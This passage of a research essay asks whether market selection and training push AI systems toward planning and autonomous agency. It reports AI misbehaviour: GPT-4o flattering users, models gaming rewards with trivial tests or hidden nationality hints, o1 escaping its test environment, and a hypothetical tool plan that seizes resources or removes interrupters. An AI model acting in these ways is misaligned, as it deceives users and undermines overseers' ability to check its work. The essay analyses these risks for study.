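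Real recommenders also change their own data by accident. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studied a campaign to weaken certain engagement loops on a short-video platform. The campaign revealed unexpectedly strong demand for the promoted content, and the recommender learned from the new clicks and then reinforced the same loops. This required only ordinary retraining on user behavior, without selection among rival recommenders.

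### Choosing a chatbot by its return rate

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o was a clearer case of selection among finished systems. According to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, engineers made many candidate versions, kept a handful that scored well on tests of intelligence and safety, and then tried these on some users. One version stood out because people preferred its answers and were more likely to come back the next day.

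OpenAI released its update on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. Selection on return visits could have favoured these traits even if nobody intended them and the model had no information that visits mattered. The published accounts don't separate this effect from changes in training, so we can't tell from them how much of the flattery came from choosing among candidate models.

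People had also chosen the measure. The Decoder reports that daily and weekly return rates had become key measures of success at ChatGPT. A return visit comes later than approval of a single reply, but the serious harms of flattery can take even longer to appear. Willison, in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, quotes OpenAI's explanation that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". An outer loop rewards only the effects that appear within the period it measures, and in this case that period was too short.

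### Training for short-sightedness on purpose

Some safety researchers want to keep AI systems short-sighted, so it matters whether selection would undo their work. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) train a system on its next action only. To keep it useful on longer tasks, an overseer adds a reward for actions that seem likely to help later. The system can then learn long-term strategies that the overseer understands, but it gets no credit for a strategy whose value becomes clear only from its results.

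In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write correct but trivial tests, which almost any program could pass. A version trained to be short-sighted earned a lower measured reward, but its programs did better on separate, high-quality tests. A company that chose between the two models by measured reward would have kept the one that wrote trivial tests.

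The overseer's judgement must also be independent of real outcomes. In another experiment, a model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then decided on each loan from the rewritten text. In the data, nationality perfectly predicted the correct decision. When Farquhar and colleagues based the reward for rewriting on the decision a frozen copy of the model then made, the model learned to hint at nationality through the tone of the rewritten text, even though its training was still short-sighted.

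Their experiments have no outer loop, but the same problem should arise with one. A developer might train twenty short-sighted models, put them to work for a month and copy the most profitable. Because profit depends on real outcomes, the developer would be selecting for effects that the training was designed to ignore. Farquhar and colleagues expect their method to reduce measured reward almost by definition, so the developer might also drop it and adopt a rival's ordinary training.

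## Planning that appears inside trained networks

Copying the more successful learners can spread far-sighted behaviour even if none of them plans. Planning could also arise inside a single network during training. A network can produce the same answer by recalling it, applying a rule of thumb, or predicting what would follow from each option. Training is a kind of selection among these computations, because it strengthens whichever ones improve the score and weakens the others.

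### How training differs from evolution

The comparison with evolution is loose. A mutation is random, while training calculates how to change every parameter. Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, give a standard rule for reinforcement learning. After each action, the change to the parameters is proportional to

(g − v) × ∇ log π(a)

Here π(a) is the probability the network gave to the action it took, g is the reward that followed, and v is the reward the network had predicted. The last factor, a gradient, is the direction in parameter space that raises the action's probability fastest. If the network predicted a reward of 5, the action becomes more likely after a reward of 7 and less likely after a reward of 4. In a network with a million parameters, one such calculation produces a million coordinated changes, whereas in evolution, mutations must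 occur and have their effects before selection can act on them.

Ordinary training adjusts a single network, so planning can't start in one rare network that others then copy. It has to develop from what the network already computes, through small changes that mostly improve the score as they happen. A partly developed planning ability that doesn't yet help may get no further, just as an animal's first poor sensors may not evolve further if they give it no advantage.

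The networks in most of these studies perform the same number of calculations per step whether they plan or not. But planning does take up parameters that could have served some other computation, which matters most in a small network.

### Plans in a box-pushing game

The clearest evidence that training can produce a planner comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. Guez and colleagues trained networks on it by *model-free* reinforcement learning, giving them neither a model of the game nor a procedure for searching through moves. Their best network solved 99 per cent of new levels, compared with 84 per cent for a rival design with a built-in ability to simulate future moves.

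The network behaved like a planner in two other ways. After training on levels with four boxes, it performed only slightly worse on levels with seven. When the researchers made it wait a few steps before its first move, it solved about 5 per cent more of the medium-difficulty levels, as one would expect if it used those steps to plan.

Guez and colleagues deliberately judged planning by behaviour. But Lind's simulated ravens also behaved like planners, and they had only learned associations. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, therefore looked inside a network of the same design. They worked with its *activations*, the temporary numbers that a network computes as it runs, in four steps:

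1. They guessed what a plan might consist of. For each square of the grid, it could include the direction in which the agent will next push a box off that square, or "never", and a similar entry for the agent's own movements.
2. They recorded the network's activations over 3,000 games, along with what the agent went on to do. They then fitted a *linear probe*, a simple weighted sum that predicts the later behaviour from the activations.
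3. They tested the probe on new games and compared it with a probe that saw only the board. A probe for one square used just 32 activations, so it could hardly have solved the puzzle itself.
4. They added to the activations the pattern that the probe associated with a different plan, and watched whether the agent followed it.

The probes that used activations did far better than those that saw only the board. Together, their predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew from both ends while the network ran, and in some cases a longer route replaced an obvious one that turned out to be blocked. When the agent had to wait five steps, the predictions also became more accurate as it waited.

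For the last step, Bush and colleagues made 200 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and another 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. Without intervention, the agent took the short route. The researchers added the "never" pattern along the short route and a direction pattern at the start of the long one. They counted the intervention as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

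| Layer of the network altered | Agent walked the long way | Same, with random patterns | Agent pushed the box the long way | Same, with random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 34% | 56% | 32% |
| 2 | 90% | 30% | 73% | 31% |
| 3 | 99% | 28% | 81% | 4% |

Random patterns worked about a third of the time in most cases, perhaps because any disturbance can divert the agent from the short route. The patterns from the probes worked much more often, which is good evidence that the agent acts on the plans the probes detect. Bush and colleagues also saw the agent planning in levels where walls appeared or disappeared. This is close to the changed-consequences test proposed for the ravens, though these were selected examples and not a measured success rate.

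This work showed less clearly how the network evaluates a plan. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, partly reverse-engineered a Sokoban network and found parameters that encode how each move changes a position. These parameters extend a route one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Obstacles produce negative values that travel back along the route and erase its last few steps, so another route can form. The network had therefore learned part of the game's rules and a way to use them, though nobody had programmed either.

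The researchers had nevertheless made planning easy to learn. The network's layout matched the grid, and it ran its layers three times for every move. When Guez and colleagues replaced the grid-like memory with a flat one, the success rate fell to 74 per cent. Training also gave each move credit for later rewards, so it was not myopic. The levels were too varied to memorize, and a wrong push often made a level unsolvable. Fixed rules and simple learning both do badly under these conditions. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a second type of network and in a second game, but leave open whether a generic agent would learn to plan in a generic environment.

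Further training may also reduce the need for planning. According to *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), extra thinking time began to help within the first 70 million training steps. After that, the benefit grew on hard levels but shrank on medium ones, possibly because the network had learned to solve them without the extra time.

### Look-ahead in chess

Chess programs usually look ahead with a search procedure that their programmers wrote. Leela Chess Zero also contains a network that proposes a move directly from the position. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) tested whether that network had learned to look ahead by itself, using puzzles that are hard to solve without considering later moves. The researchers used *activation patching*, which means they copied activations from one run of the network into another and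 checked how the output changed. Patching the activations at squares where later moves in the winning line would land had an unusually large effect on the network's choice of first move.

This showed that the network looks ahead along one line of play, but not that it compares several lines, as a planner choosing between actions would. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, later found evidence that the network considers more than one line and processes positions up to seven moves ahead. How far it looks depends heavily on the position.

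Learned look-ahead doesn't always decide the move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examines puzzles that the network gets wrong and attributes the failures to learned habits that override look-ahead. If a test found planning circuits in a commercial system, buyers would still need other evidence to know how often the system's actions depend on them.

### Preparing for later words

Language models begin with *pre-training*, in which they learn to predict the next token of existing text. This objective is not entirely myopic. When a model predicts a later token, it uses activations from earlier ones, so training can adjust the earlier computations to help with the later prediction.

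*Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024) uses the term *pre-caching* for when a model computes something that doesn't help with the next token but will help with later ones. It contrasts this with a simpler possibility, *breadcrumbs*, in which the model computes only what helps with the next token and some of it happens to be useful later. Suppose a model is writing "The total for the 12 cartridges is 540 dollars". If it multiplies 12 by the unit price while writing "for the", it is pre-caching, because those words don't depend on the answer. If it works out that the sentence is about a price in order to choose "total", and this later helps it choose "dollars", that is an example of breadcrumbs.

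The same work trained models myopically, giving earlier computations no credit for helping later predictions. The results suggested that GPT-2, a small model from 2019, did little pre-caching, though pre-caching became more important in larger models. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) adds evidence for breadcrumbs. In the model Gemma 2, the features most useful for predicting up to five tokens ahead tended also to help directly with the next token. How far ahead models compute also depended on the task in *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025). Small models that produced text from a formal grammar computed mainly for the next few tokens, while models that had to find a path through a network of points also computed a good deal about later ones.

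Being able to read a future word from a model's activations isn't enough to show that the model planned it. As Hanna and Ameisen (2026) point out in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, a model that always counts 0, 2, 4, 6 is easy to predict many steps ahead but doesn't need a plan.

### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

Rhyming poetry gives a cleaner test, because each line has to end in a word that both rhymes and makes sense. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported that its model Claude 3.5 Haiku can plan a rhyme before it starts a line. They had expected it to write word by word and look for a rhyme only at the end. After a first line ending in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line, which ended in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the line ended in "habit" and the words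 leading up to it changed as well. When they inserted a planned word of their own in 25 other poems, the model ended its line with that word 70 per cent of the time. They found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, although their method may have missed some.

Work on open models in 2026 produced more mixed results. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, could read the coming rhyme from activations at the line break in the larger models of three families. They replaced those activations with ones from a poem with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, this switched the model to the other rhyme up to 63 per cent of the time. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B it had almost no effect, and only altering the last word of the first line changed the rhyme. Those models may simply refer back to that word when they need a rhyme. The test used only five pairs of prompts per model,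 but the difference between models was clear. Size alone can't explain it, since the Llama model is more than twice as large as the Gemma one.

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, reach a conclusion more favourable to planning. They tested 23 open models and report implicit planning in models with as few as a billion parameters. Their method adds a vector to the activations at either the last word of the first line or the line break, whichever works better. Changing the activations at the last word may only change the sound the model has to rhyme with, so success there is weak evidence of a plan. In a more persuasive test, they removed the first line and the final word of the poem and asked the model to complete what was left. It restored the original rhyme more often than chance, so the remaining words did tend to lead towards that rhyme. Some of this effect could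 come from the subject of the poem, since a first line about fright makes a second line about night more likely whether or not the model plans.

Hanna and Ameisen set a stricter standard, under which a model plans only if its internal representation of a later word causes it to write that word and also shapes the words before it. In their simplest test, models completed "Someone who handles financial records is". A model should write "an" only if it already represents "accountant". Qwen-3 models with up to 1.7 billion parameters always wrote "a", while the 14-billion version wrote "an" in more than 80 per cent of the cases that called for it. Removing the "accountant" features made "an" less likely. But on rhyming couplets, the same models did not meet the second condition. Altering the rhyme features often changed the last word, but the words before it didn't lead to the new rhyme any better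 than the old ones had. Even the largest model they examined in this way seldom planned several tokens ahead.

Their explanation fits the idea of training as selection. Planning is hard to implement, so a model may adopt it only after exhausting simpler ways to improve its predictions. Each kind of planning must also improve predictions enough on its own to be learned. Choices between "a" and "an" are far more common in training text than rhyming couplets, so a small model may learn to plan for the right article but not for a rhyme.

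Hanna and Ameisen also suggest that pre-training puts little pressure on a model to plan. If the model does not anticipate "accountant" and predicts "a", it is penalized, but the training text then supplies "an" and the mistake has no further effect. A model that learns by reinforcement from its own output has to continue from "a", so failing to plan does more harm, as it did when the Sokoban agent pushed a box into a corner. Nobody has yet tested this in their setting. If this is right, results from the open models in these studies may understate planning in commercial systems that have had much more reinforcement learning. Those systems can also write out a plan in words, which these experiments on hidden activations did not examine.

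### What success at long goals requires

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that any agent that succeeds at a sufficiently varied set of multi-step goals must encode a *world model*, which here means an estimate of how likely each action in each situation is to lead to each outcome. Unlike the experiments, which concern particular networks, the proof holds for any kind of training or internal design.

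It makes several assumptions about the environment. The number of situations is finite, the agent can observe everything relevant, the probabilities never change, at least two actions are available, and the agent can get from any situation to any other. The agent always responds in the same way to the same history and goal. A goal can consist of up to n subgoals in order, or a choice between several such sequences. For every goal of this kind, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If P is the true probability of an outcome, anyone who can observe the agent's choices can then work out an estimate with an error of at most

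√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For an outcome that happens half the time, a perfect agent with 51 subgoals encodes the probability to within 0.10, and one with 201 subgoals encodes it to within 0.05. An agent that achieves only a quarter of the best possible success rate (δ = 0.75) still encodes it to within 0.10 at 201 subgoals, so even an agent that often fails at long goals must have an accurate model.

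The proof relies on giving the agent choices between goals. Suppose that a purchasing agent must place ten orders with supplier A and commit beforehand to one of two goals: that at most r orders arrive on time, or that more than r do. A good agent picks the second goal when r is 0 and the first when r is 10, so it switches somewhere in between. If on-time delivery has a probability of 0.7, the best agent switches at r = 7, from which an observer can infer that the probability is between about 0.65 and 0.74. With 100 orders, the range narrows to about 0.69 to 0.70.

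A second theorem covers myopic agents, which pursue only goals they can reach with their next action. Such an agent can perform perfectly without encoding any of these probabilities. For example, a service filling one order has to pick the better of two suppliers, but it does not need an estimate of how reliable either one is.

Richens and colleagues also trained agents in a random environment with 20 situations and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The recovered model still became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals, at about the rate the theorem predicts.

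This theorem implies that if customers keep the systems that succeed at many different multi-step tasks, the survivors will tend to encode a model of their surroundings, even if nobody intended them to. The result is weaker for systems with one job, such as restocking toner, because they never face the variety of goals that the proof requires. The theorem also assumes that earlier states can be reached again, so it doesn't strictly cover many real settings. For example, a bankrupt company can't get back to where it was, and neither can a Sokoban player who has pushed a box into a corner.

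### Why a world model is not a lasting goal

Richens and colleagues say they prove that the agent's policy contains a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan. A huge table listing the right action for every goal and history would also satisfy the theorem, although looking up an entry would involve no prediction. The term "world model" is also loose. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people apply it to anything from video generators to learned simulators, and that even a policy for choosing actions can count as implicitly containing one.

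In the proof, the goal is an input, and the agent pursues whichever one it receives, so the theorem does not show that an agent has any goal of its own. Nothing in the proof implies that an agent would keep pursuing a goal after a user replaced it, or gather resources between requests.

The Sokoban agent shows the same gap, even though it does plan. It was rewarded for solving the current level within 120 steps, and the plans that the probes found were routes for that level. Money or computing power would not have helped it, and training did not reward it for protecting one level's plan for the next.

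A world model makes it easier to add a lasting goal later. Richens and colleagues point out that an accurate model can in principle be used to find good actions for any well-defined objective, without new experience of the environment. A purchasing agent that had only filled week-long orders might already encode how often customers pay late. If its owner then gave it a year-long assignment, it could use that information to work out how much cash to hold back.

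## The economic case for agents and the case for bounded services

A program that has learned how often customers pay late can advise a clerk, or it can place the orders and hold the cash itself. A program that only advises has no bank account, so it has much less opportunity to accumulate resources. Which kind of program businesses buy therefore affects what competition can select for.

### A proposal to stop at advice

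Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, proposed that developers of advanced AI build tools instead of agents. Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, was criticising a research institute that he thought assumed advanced AI would be an agent. In his scheme, a tool and an agent both calculate which action would maximise a chosen quantity, given their data. The tool then explains the result to its user, while the agent carries out the action. Google Maps, his main example, scores possible routes and displays the best one, which the driver can ignore. Karnofsky thought programmers could leave out the execution step in far more capable systems too, because nearly all software keeps it separate from the calculation.

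By this definition, a tool can plan. A route finder, for example, predicts the results of a sequence of turns and leaves only the driving to someone else. A market that sold only tools could therefore still select for better planning.

Some people had told Karnofsky that teams would build agents anyway, to gain power before their rivals did. He replied that anybody so reckless would also ignore theories about how to give an agent safe goals, and that the remedy was security measures to stop people launching unsafe agents. His reply answers the institute he was criticising, but it doesn't show that tools would remain in use under competition. Karnofsky had also suspected that the distinction between tools and agents explained why so few experts worried about AI. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016), he wrote that he no longer thought experts had strong reasons for their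 lack of concern, because no established field had the relevant expertise.

### What approval costs

The independent researcher Gwern answered the proposal in 2016 with *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay since extended. Gwern makes two logically independent claims: that agents will earn more than tools, and that they will become more intelligent.

The economic claim starts from Amdahl's law, the principle that speeding up one step of a process helps less and less as the other steps take up more of the total time. Suppose software takes five minutes to prepare an order and a clerk takes five to approve it. If better software needs only 30 seconds, the total falls from ten minutes to five and a half, and even instant software couldn't bring it below five. Removing the clerk would have doubled the speed with the old software, but with the new software it makes the process eleven times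 as fast.

Speed is worth paying for only if somebody is waiting. Gwern's example is high-frequency trading, where a human in the loop would be crippling, but toner that arrives tomorrow morning can wait five minutes for a signature. For most purchases, the clerk's wages and the occasional missed discount matter more. Let a be the total cost of approving one order, including delay. Let e be the software's error rate, k the share of errors that the clerk catches, and L the loss from an error that nobody catches. An agent that acts at once is cheaper when

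a > e × k × L

The right side is the average loss that the clerk prevents. In the table, approval costs 1.50 dollars per order.

| Situation | Average cost per order, tool and clerk | Average cost per order, agent |
|---|---|---|
| 2% errors, 50 dollars each, clerk catches 80% | $1.70 | $1.00 |
| 2% errors, 200 dollars each, clerk catches 80% | $2.30 | $4.00 |
| 0.5% errors, 200 dollars each, clerk catches 80% | $1.70 | $1.00 |
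| 2% errors, 200 dollars each, clerk catches 20% | $4.70 | $4.00 |

Better software strengthens the case for the agent, because the clerk costs the same but has fewer errors to catch. Inattention also strengthens it, and Gwern expects people to check less as they come to trust a system. In advanced chess, where a person and a program play as a team, the human players at first chose most moves themselves and later chose among the program's suggestions. According to Gwern, from about 2007 the humans' mistakes, including misclicks, increasingly decided games. In such a case k is negative, and the agent would be the better choice even if approval were free.

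A company can let an agent handle some orders alone and have a clerk approve the rest. Suppose that an error costs 50 dollars on nine orders in ten and 500 on the tenth, the error rate is 2 per cent, and the clerk catches 80 per cent of errors. The average cost per order is 1.90 dollars if the agent handles everything alone, 1.88 if the clerk approves everything, and 1.25 if the clerk approves only the large orders. In this example, the cheapest arrangement leaves most orders to the agent but keeps the clerk for the large ones, which counts against the claim that agents will take over entirely.

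The calculation also depends on who pays for mistakes. If an error costs $200 but a supplier bears $150 of that, the company faces only the $50 cost in the first row of the table. It chooses the agent, even though the clerk would be cheaper once the supplier's losses are counted. Competition selects among companies by the costs they bear themselves.

### Learning by acting

Gwern considers the claim about intelligence the more important one. A system that chooses its own actions can choose which parts of an input to examine, how long to compute, which examples to train on and which experiments to run. A fixed program can use only what it receives. For instance, a record of random arm movements would probably contain no successful grips for a robot to learn from, but a robot that tries a movement, measures how close it came and tries again can improve.

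The advantage of choosing which data to collect can be very large. Suppose a supplier gives a discount on orders above some secret amount between 0 and 1,000 dollars. A buyer relying on past orders of random sizes would need about 2,000 of them to locate the threshold to within a dollar. A buyer that picks its own order sizes can halve the remaining range each time and locate it with ten orders.

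But a tool could propose the same ten orders for a clerk to approve. At the costs in the table's second row, the ten tests would cost 23 dollars with the clerk and 40 without. Karnofsky had suggested a similar tool, which would treat its data as fixed and explain how to collect more if it needed to. In his proposal, people could drop a review step once experience showed that it was unnecessary. Most of this learning advantage comes from choosing the data well, and human approval removes it only when there are too many experiments to review or they run too fast.

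Gwern's strongest example is AlphaGo, which first learned to predict human moves and then rose from professional to superhuman level by playing many games against itself. Nobody could have approved every move, but the games were simulated, so a bad move harmed no one. A developer can train a program this way and then sell it as an adviser that shows a player the best move. Many of Gwern's other examples, such as a network that decides which part of an image to examine, involve no action outside the computer. These examples are good evidence that AI developers will use agent-like methods in training, but weaker evidence that customers will receive agents.

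Gwern also offers a short proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, since an agent can always choose to do nothing except give advice. He adds that the agent needs enough data to learn when not to act and enough time to benefit from exploring. He also acknowledges that agents are harder to build and can need far more computing to train. The proof compares only the best possible performance, so in the earlier condition for when planning is worthwhile, q − c > p, it would show that q is at least as high as p but would leave the cost c unknown.

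### The plan that uses the planner

Stuart Armstrong's *Tools want to become agents* gives a reason tools might become agents that doesn't depend on what customers prefer. Suppose somebody asks a very capable tool for the best plan to reach a goal with the resources available. The tool is one of those resources, and Armstrong argues that for almost any goal, the best plan would be to turn it into an agent with that goal. This step might not be explicit in the plan. The plan could involve copying the tool's software into another system, or leading people to consult the tool constantly and do whatever it recommends.

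Bostrom raised a related worry in a passage of *Superintelligence* that Gwern quotes. A program that searches widely for ways to meet its criterion might find a plan that starts by acquiring more computing power and eliminating anyone who might interrupt.

One objection is that a system able to find such a plan must already be a planner, because it has to predict what would happen if somebody put it in charge. A service with a fixed cash reserve can't make that prediction. Armstrong's argument therefore explains, at most, how a system that makes plans without acting on them could start acting on them, not how a market turns non-planners into planners.

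A commenter on the post objected that a tool told to produce a finite amount of something and then stop would disobey by creating an agent that never stops. Armstrong replied that an instruction to suggest a plan and stop doesn't limit what the plan contains. Both points seem right, and which one matters depends on which plans the tool can consider. Google Maps can't recommend its own promotion, because its plans consist only of roads. A language model that advises on purchasing costs could easily recommend an automated buyer, as a human consultant might. It could do so without wanting to become that buyer, and the manager would still have to agree.

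### General capability without a general agent

Drexler argues that broad capability doesn't depend on agents, though he doesn't deny that companies will build them. In his model of comprehensive AI services, the general ability lies in research and development, and one of the services develops new services. If customers in the office-supplies market started ordering laboratory glassware, a general purchasing agent would have to learn about glassware. Under Drexler's model, a development service would instead build and test a service for buying glassware, and none of the older services would need to change. If AI also automated AI research, the whole collection of services could improve quickly without any one system rewriting itself.

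Drexler also addresses the problem that humans are slow. He separates basic AI research from applications that act in the world, and argues that people can guide and monitor the research without taking part in its fastest loop. He treats human oversight of design work as a source of value. For example, a customer who sees three proposals for a stockroom may notice that none of them leaves space for the door.

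He also argues that competition gives companies little incentive to hand strategic decisions to AI. The approval condition supports this argument. Suppose a manager spends 500 dollars' worth of time reviewing a contract, and a mistake in it would lose the company a million dollars. If the software errs 2 per cent of the time and the manager catches 80 per cent of the errors, the review prevents an average loss of 16,000 dollars. Companies make few decisions of this size, so they save little by leaving the manager out.

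Boundaries between services are also convenient places to check the work. Suppose an order passes through five services, each correct 98 per cent of the time. Without checks, the order succeeds about 90 per cent of the time. If a check after each stage finds and corrects nine errors in ten, it succeeds about 99 per cent of the time. At 20 cents each, the checks are worthwhile if a successful order is worth more than about 12 dollars. An agent could run the same checks, but they are easier to write when each stage has a fixed input and output.

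Drexler himself lists some difficulties with the services model. Services could make it easier for somebody to build a dangerous agent, and competition may favour advice that appeals to people for bad reasons. He also calls for more study of the conditions that would keep a collection of services from behaving like an agent. Another objection is that somebody who wants more money, and doesn't care how it is earned, would pay well for a system that takes an open-ended instruction to earn it. Bounded services could do the productive work, but somebody would still have to decide what to do next.

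The computer scientist Boaz Barak replied to Gwern that tools and agents will specialize more than they compete. He accepts that agents are useful and that a world restricted to tools would give up some economic benefits. But he thinks training on static data is the most efficient way to turn computing power into intelligence, so large predictors will do most of the intellectual work even inside an agent. Barak was writing when GPT-3.5 was a leading example of such a predictor, and developers have since added much more reinforcement learning. Even if he is right that predictors will do most of the intellectual work, a shared predictor makes agents cheaper to build, because a company only has to add the parts that act.

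In 2025, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed Scientist AI, a system deliberately designed to have no goals of its own. One part would generate theories that explain the available data, and another would use those theories to answer questions and give the probability of each answer. Besides helping with research, the system could act as a guardrail by estimating the chance that another AI's proposed action would cause harm, and blocking the action if the risk was too high.

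A cheap guardrail could help agents more than it helps tools. Suppose it costs 2 cents per order, catches 80 per cent of errors, as the clerk does, and raises no false alarms. With a 2 per cent error rate and 200 dollars at stake, the agent's average cost per order falls from 4 dollars to 82 cents, below the 2.30 dollars for a tool with a clerk. A company that had rejected agents as too risky would now buy one. The market would then contain a valuable non-agentic system, the guardrail, but also more agents.

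### RAND's two worlds

Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI’s Economic Potential*, a report from the research organisation RAND, estimated how much an economy would gain from agents. In its Tool World, AI only assists people. In its Agent World, AI can also replace them. Slightly simplified, a country's output in Agent World is

Y = K^0.35 × [A(H + ωN)]^0.65

K is physical capital, A is the level of technology, H is the number of human workers and N the number of AI agents, each of which does the work of ω people. In Tool World, N is zero.

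The same difference applies to research, which improves technology. Tools raise each human researcher's output by between 10 and 90 per cent, so a thousand researchers with tools can do the work of at most 1,900 without them. In Agent World, firms can create more researchers by buying computing hardware, and their number can later grow faster as hardware gets cheaper. Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times for the years 2025 to 2045, drawing uncertain values at random from wide ranges.

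| Scenario | Average annual growth | Median annual growth | Average output in 2045, relative to no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.00 |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.03 |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.68 |

On average, Agent World's output in 2045 is 3.55 times that of Tool World. A few runs with explosive growth raise this average considerably. Compounding the median growth rates for 20 years gives a ratio of only about 1.65, which is closer to a typical run. Tool World comes out ahead in 2 per cent of the runs, when agents are inefficient and short of computing power. The results depend most on how many agents a unit of computing can support and how much society invests in computing. Agents make little difference to growth while they make up less than a quarter of the research workforce.

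Many of the model's assumptions favour agents. Every agent is at least as productive as a person and a perfect substitute for one, the transition causes no disruption, and the safety problems are already solved. Sytsma describes the result as an upper bound and calls Agent World's lead unsurprising, since the model ties Tool World to the growth of the human population. Even under these assumptions, Tool World would be the better choice if it brought safety or other benefits worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times current annual output, depending on the planner's attitude to risk.

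The model has no competing companies, so it estimates the gains from Agent World but not whether competition would lead anyone to them. It also doesn't test Drexler's proposal, because the two worlds differ in whether AI can work without people, and Drexler expects services to automate human tasks thoroughly, including research. An economy of fully automated services, each with a fixed scope and budget, could have much of Agent World's growth without any open-ended agent.

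### Three different outcomes

People who argue about tools and agents often conflate three predictions: that companies will build agents, that agents will displace tools, and that tools will become agents.

Gwern, Drexler and Barak all accept the prediction that companies will build agents. The prediction requires only that, for some tasks, approval costs more than it saves. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that AI laboratories are trying to build agents because users want them and building them makes business sense.

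Agents would displace tools only if they won on most tasks and the exceptions were too few to sustain demand for tools. Gwern's example is YouTube's switch to a recommender that learned from hours of later viewing. The lead researcher called the switch "the largest single launch improvement in YouTube for two years". The new system learned over a longer horizon than the one it replaced, but it still only recommended videos and viewers decided whether to watch them, so the product remained a tool in Karnofsky's sense.

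For tools to become agents, the systems themselves or modified versions of them have to change. Owners can remove the approval step, which gives a system more autonomy but no new ability to plan. Training could add that ability. *Aren't AIs just tools?* argues that AI systems tend to become more driven as developers train them to be more effective, and cites OpenAI's o1 model, which escaped its test environment to fix a broken test. The Sokoban networks are better evidence that training on hard tasks can produce planning, but their plans did not extend past the end of the level.

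Commercial selection could also turn a tool into an agent, and Gwern applies this idea to Karnofsky's example, Google Maps. Google presumably tests variants of the program on its users and keeps the ones that increase use. Drivers follow the directions, which changes traffic, and the program then receives the new traffic data. Gwern concludes that Google Maps has "evolved into an Agent AI" with a hidden goal, whatever its designers intended.

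That conclusion goes further than the example supports. Repeated tests could favour versions that make drivers more dependent on the app, much as copying the more accurate news recommenders increased how much their simulated readers changed. No version would need to predict that drivers would become dependent, and the route finder would still plan only routes. If Google stopped selecting versions by how much people used them, the shift towards dependence would stop too, whereas an agent trying to increase use would keep looking for ways to increase it.

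## The shift from chat assistants to autonomous agents, 2023 to 2026

At the start of 2023, the AI products most people knew were chat assistants. By the end of 2026, the same companies also sold systems that shop, fix software and work continuously on computers of their own. Gwern had predicted this kind of change, and competition may have caused it. Or a few laboratories may simply have decided to build agents and had enough money to keep trying until customers wanted them.

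### From plugins to always-on agents

ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, answered questions and left any action to the user. Later products carried out more and more of those actions themselves.

| Date | Product | What it could do |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | ChatGPT plugins (OpenAI) | Call outside services during a chat, for example to search for flights |
| March 2023 | AutoGPT (open-source program) | Take a goal and prompt GPT-4 repeatedly to choose the next step |
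| March 2024 | Devin (Cognition) | Write, run and correct code for an assigned job |
| October 2024 | Computer use (Anthropic) | Operate a computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard |
| December 2024 | Deep Research (Google) | Search the web repeatedly and write a report |
| January 2025 | Operator (OpenAI) | Fill in forms and place orders in a web browser |
| February 2025 | Claude Code (Anthropic) | Edit files, run commands and fix errors in a programmer's project |
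| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent (OpenAI) | Browse, research and run code from inside ChatGPT |

In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues treat Deep Research as a typical agent because nobody oversees the steps between the request and the finished report.

OpenAI ended plugins in April 2024 and closed the separate Operator site soon after building Operator's abilities into ChatGPT agent.

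In 2026, agents became available on phones and through ordinary subscriptions. According to Shivam's *AI in 2026*, Google announced in May that Gemini would order food and book rides across supported Android apps, and in June Apple introduced a version of Siri that can act across apps. In September, Meta launched Muse, a personal agent with its own virtual machine and browser. International Business Times' *OpenAI Is Entering The Agent Field With 'Dots'* (2026) reported that OpenAI launched a similar always-on product later that month. Each "dot" has its own cloud computer and can connect to more than 4,000 apps, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants to Connect Dots AI Agent to New Users* (2026). On 2 December, OpenAI began offering dots to subscribers paying $20 a month.

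Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI lets businesses claim ChatGPT profiles and launch their own agents* that businesses can now run agents inside ChatGPT, where customers can question them. The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 reports in *AI三巨頭推新品 戰火延燒企業應用* that Google previewed an "agent swarm", which divides one instruction among several agents.

On Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale, these products gained autonomy and efficacy. The launches alone don't show how far the systems predict the consequences of their actions.

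### How long a task agents can finish

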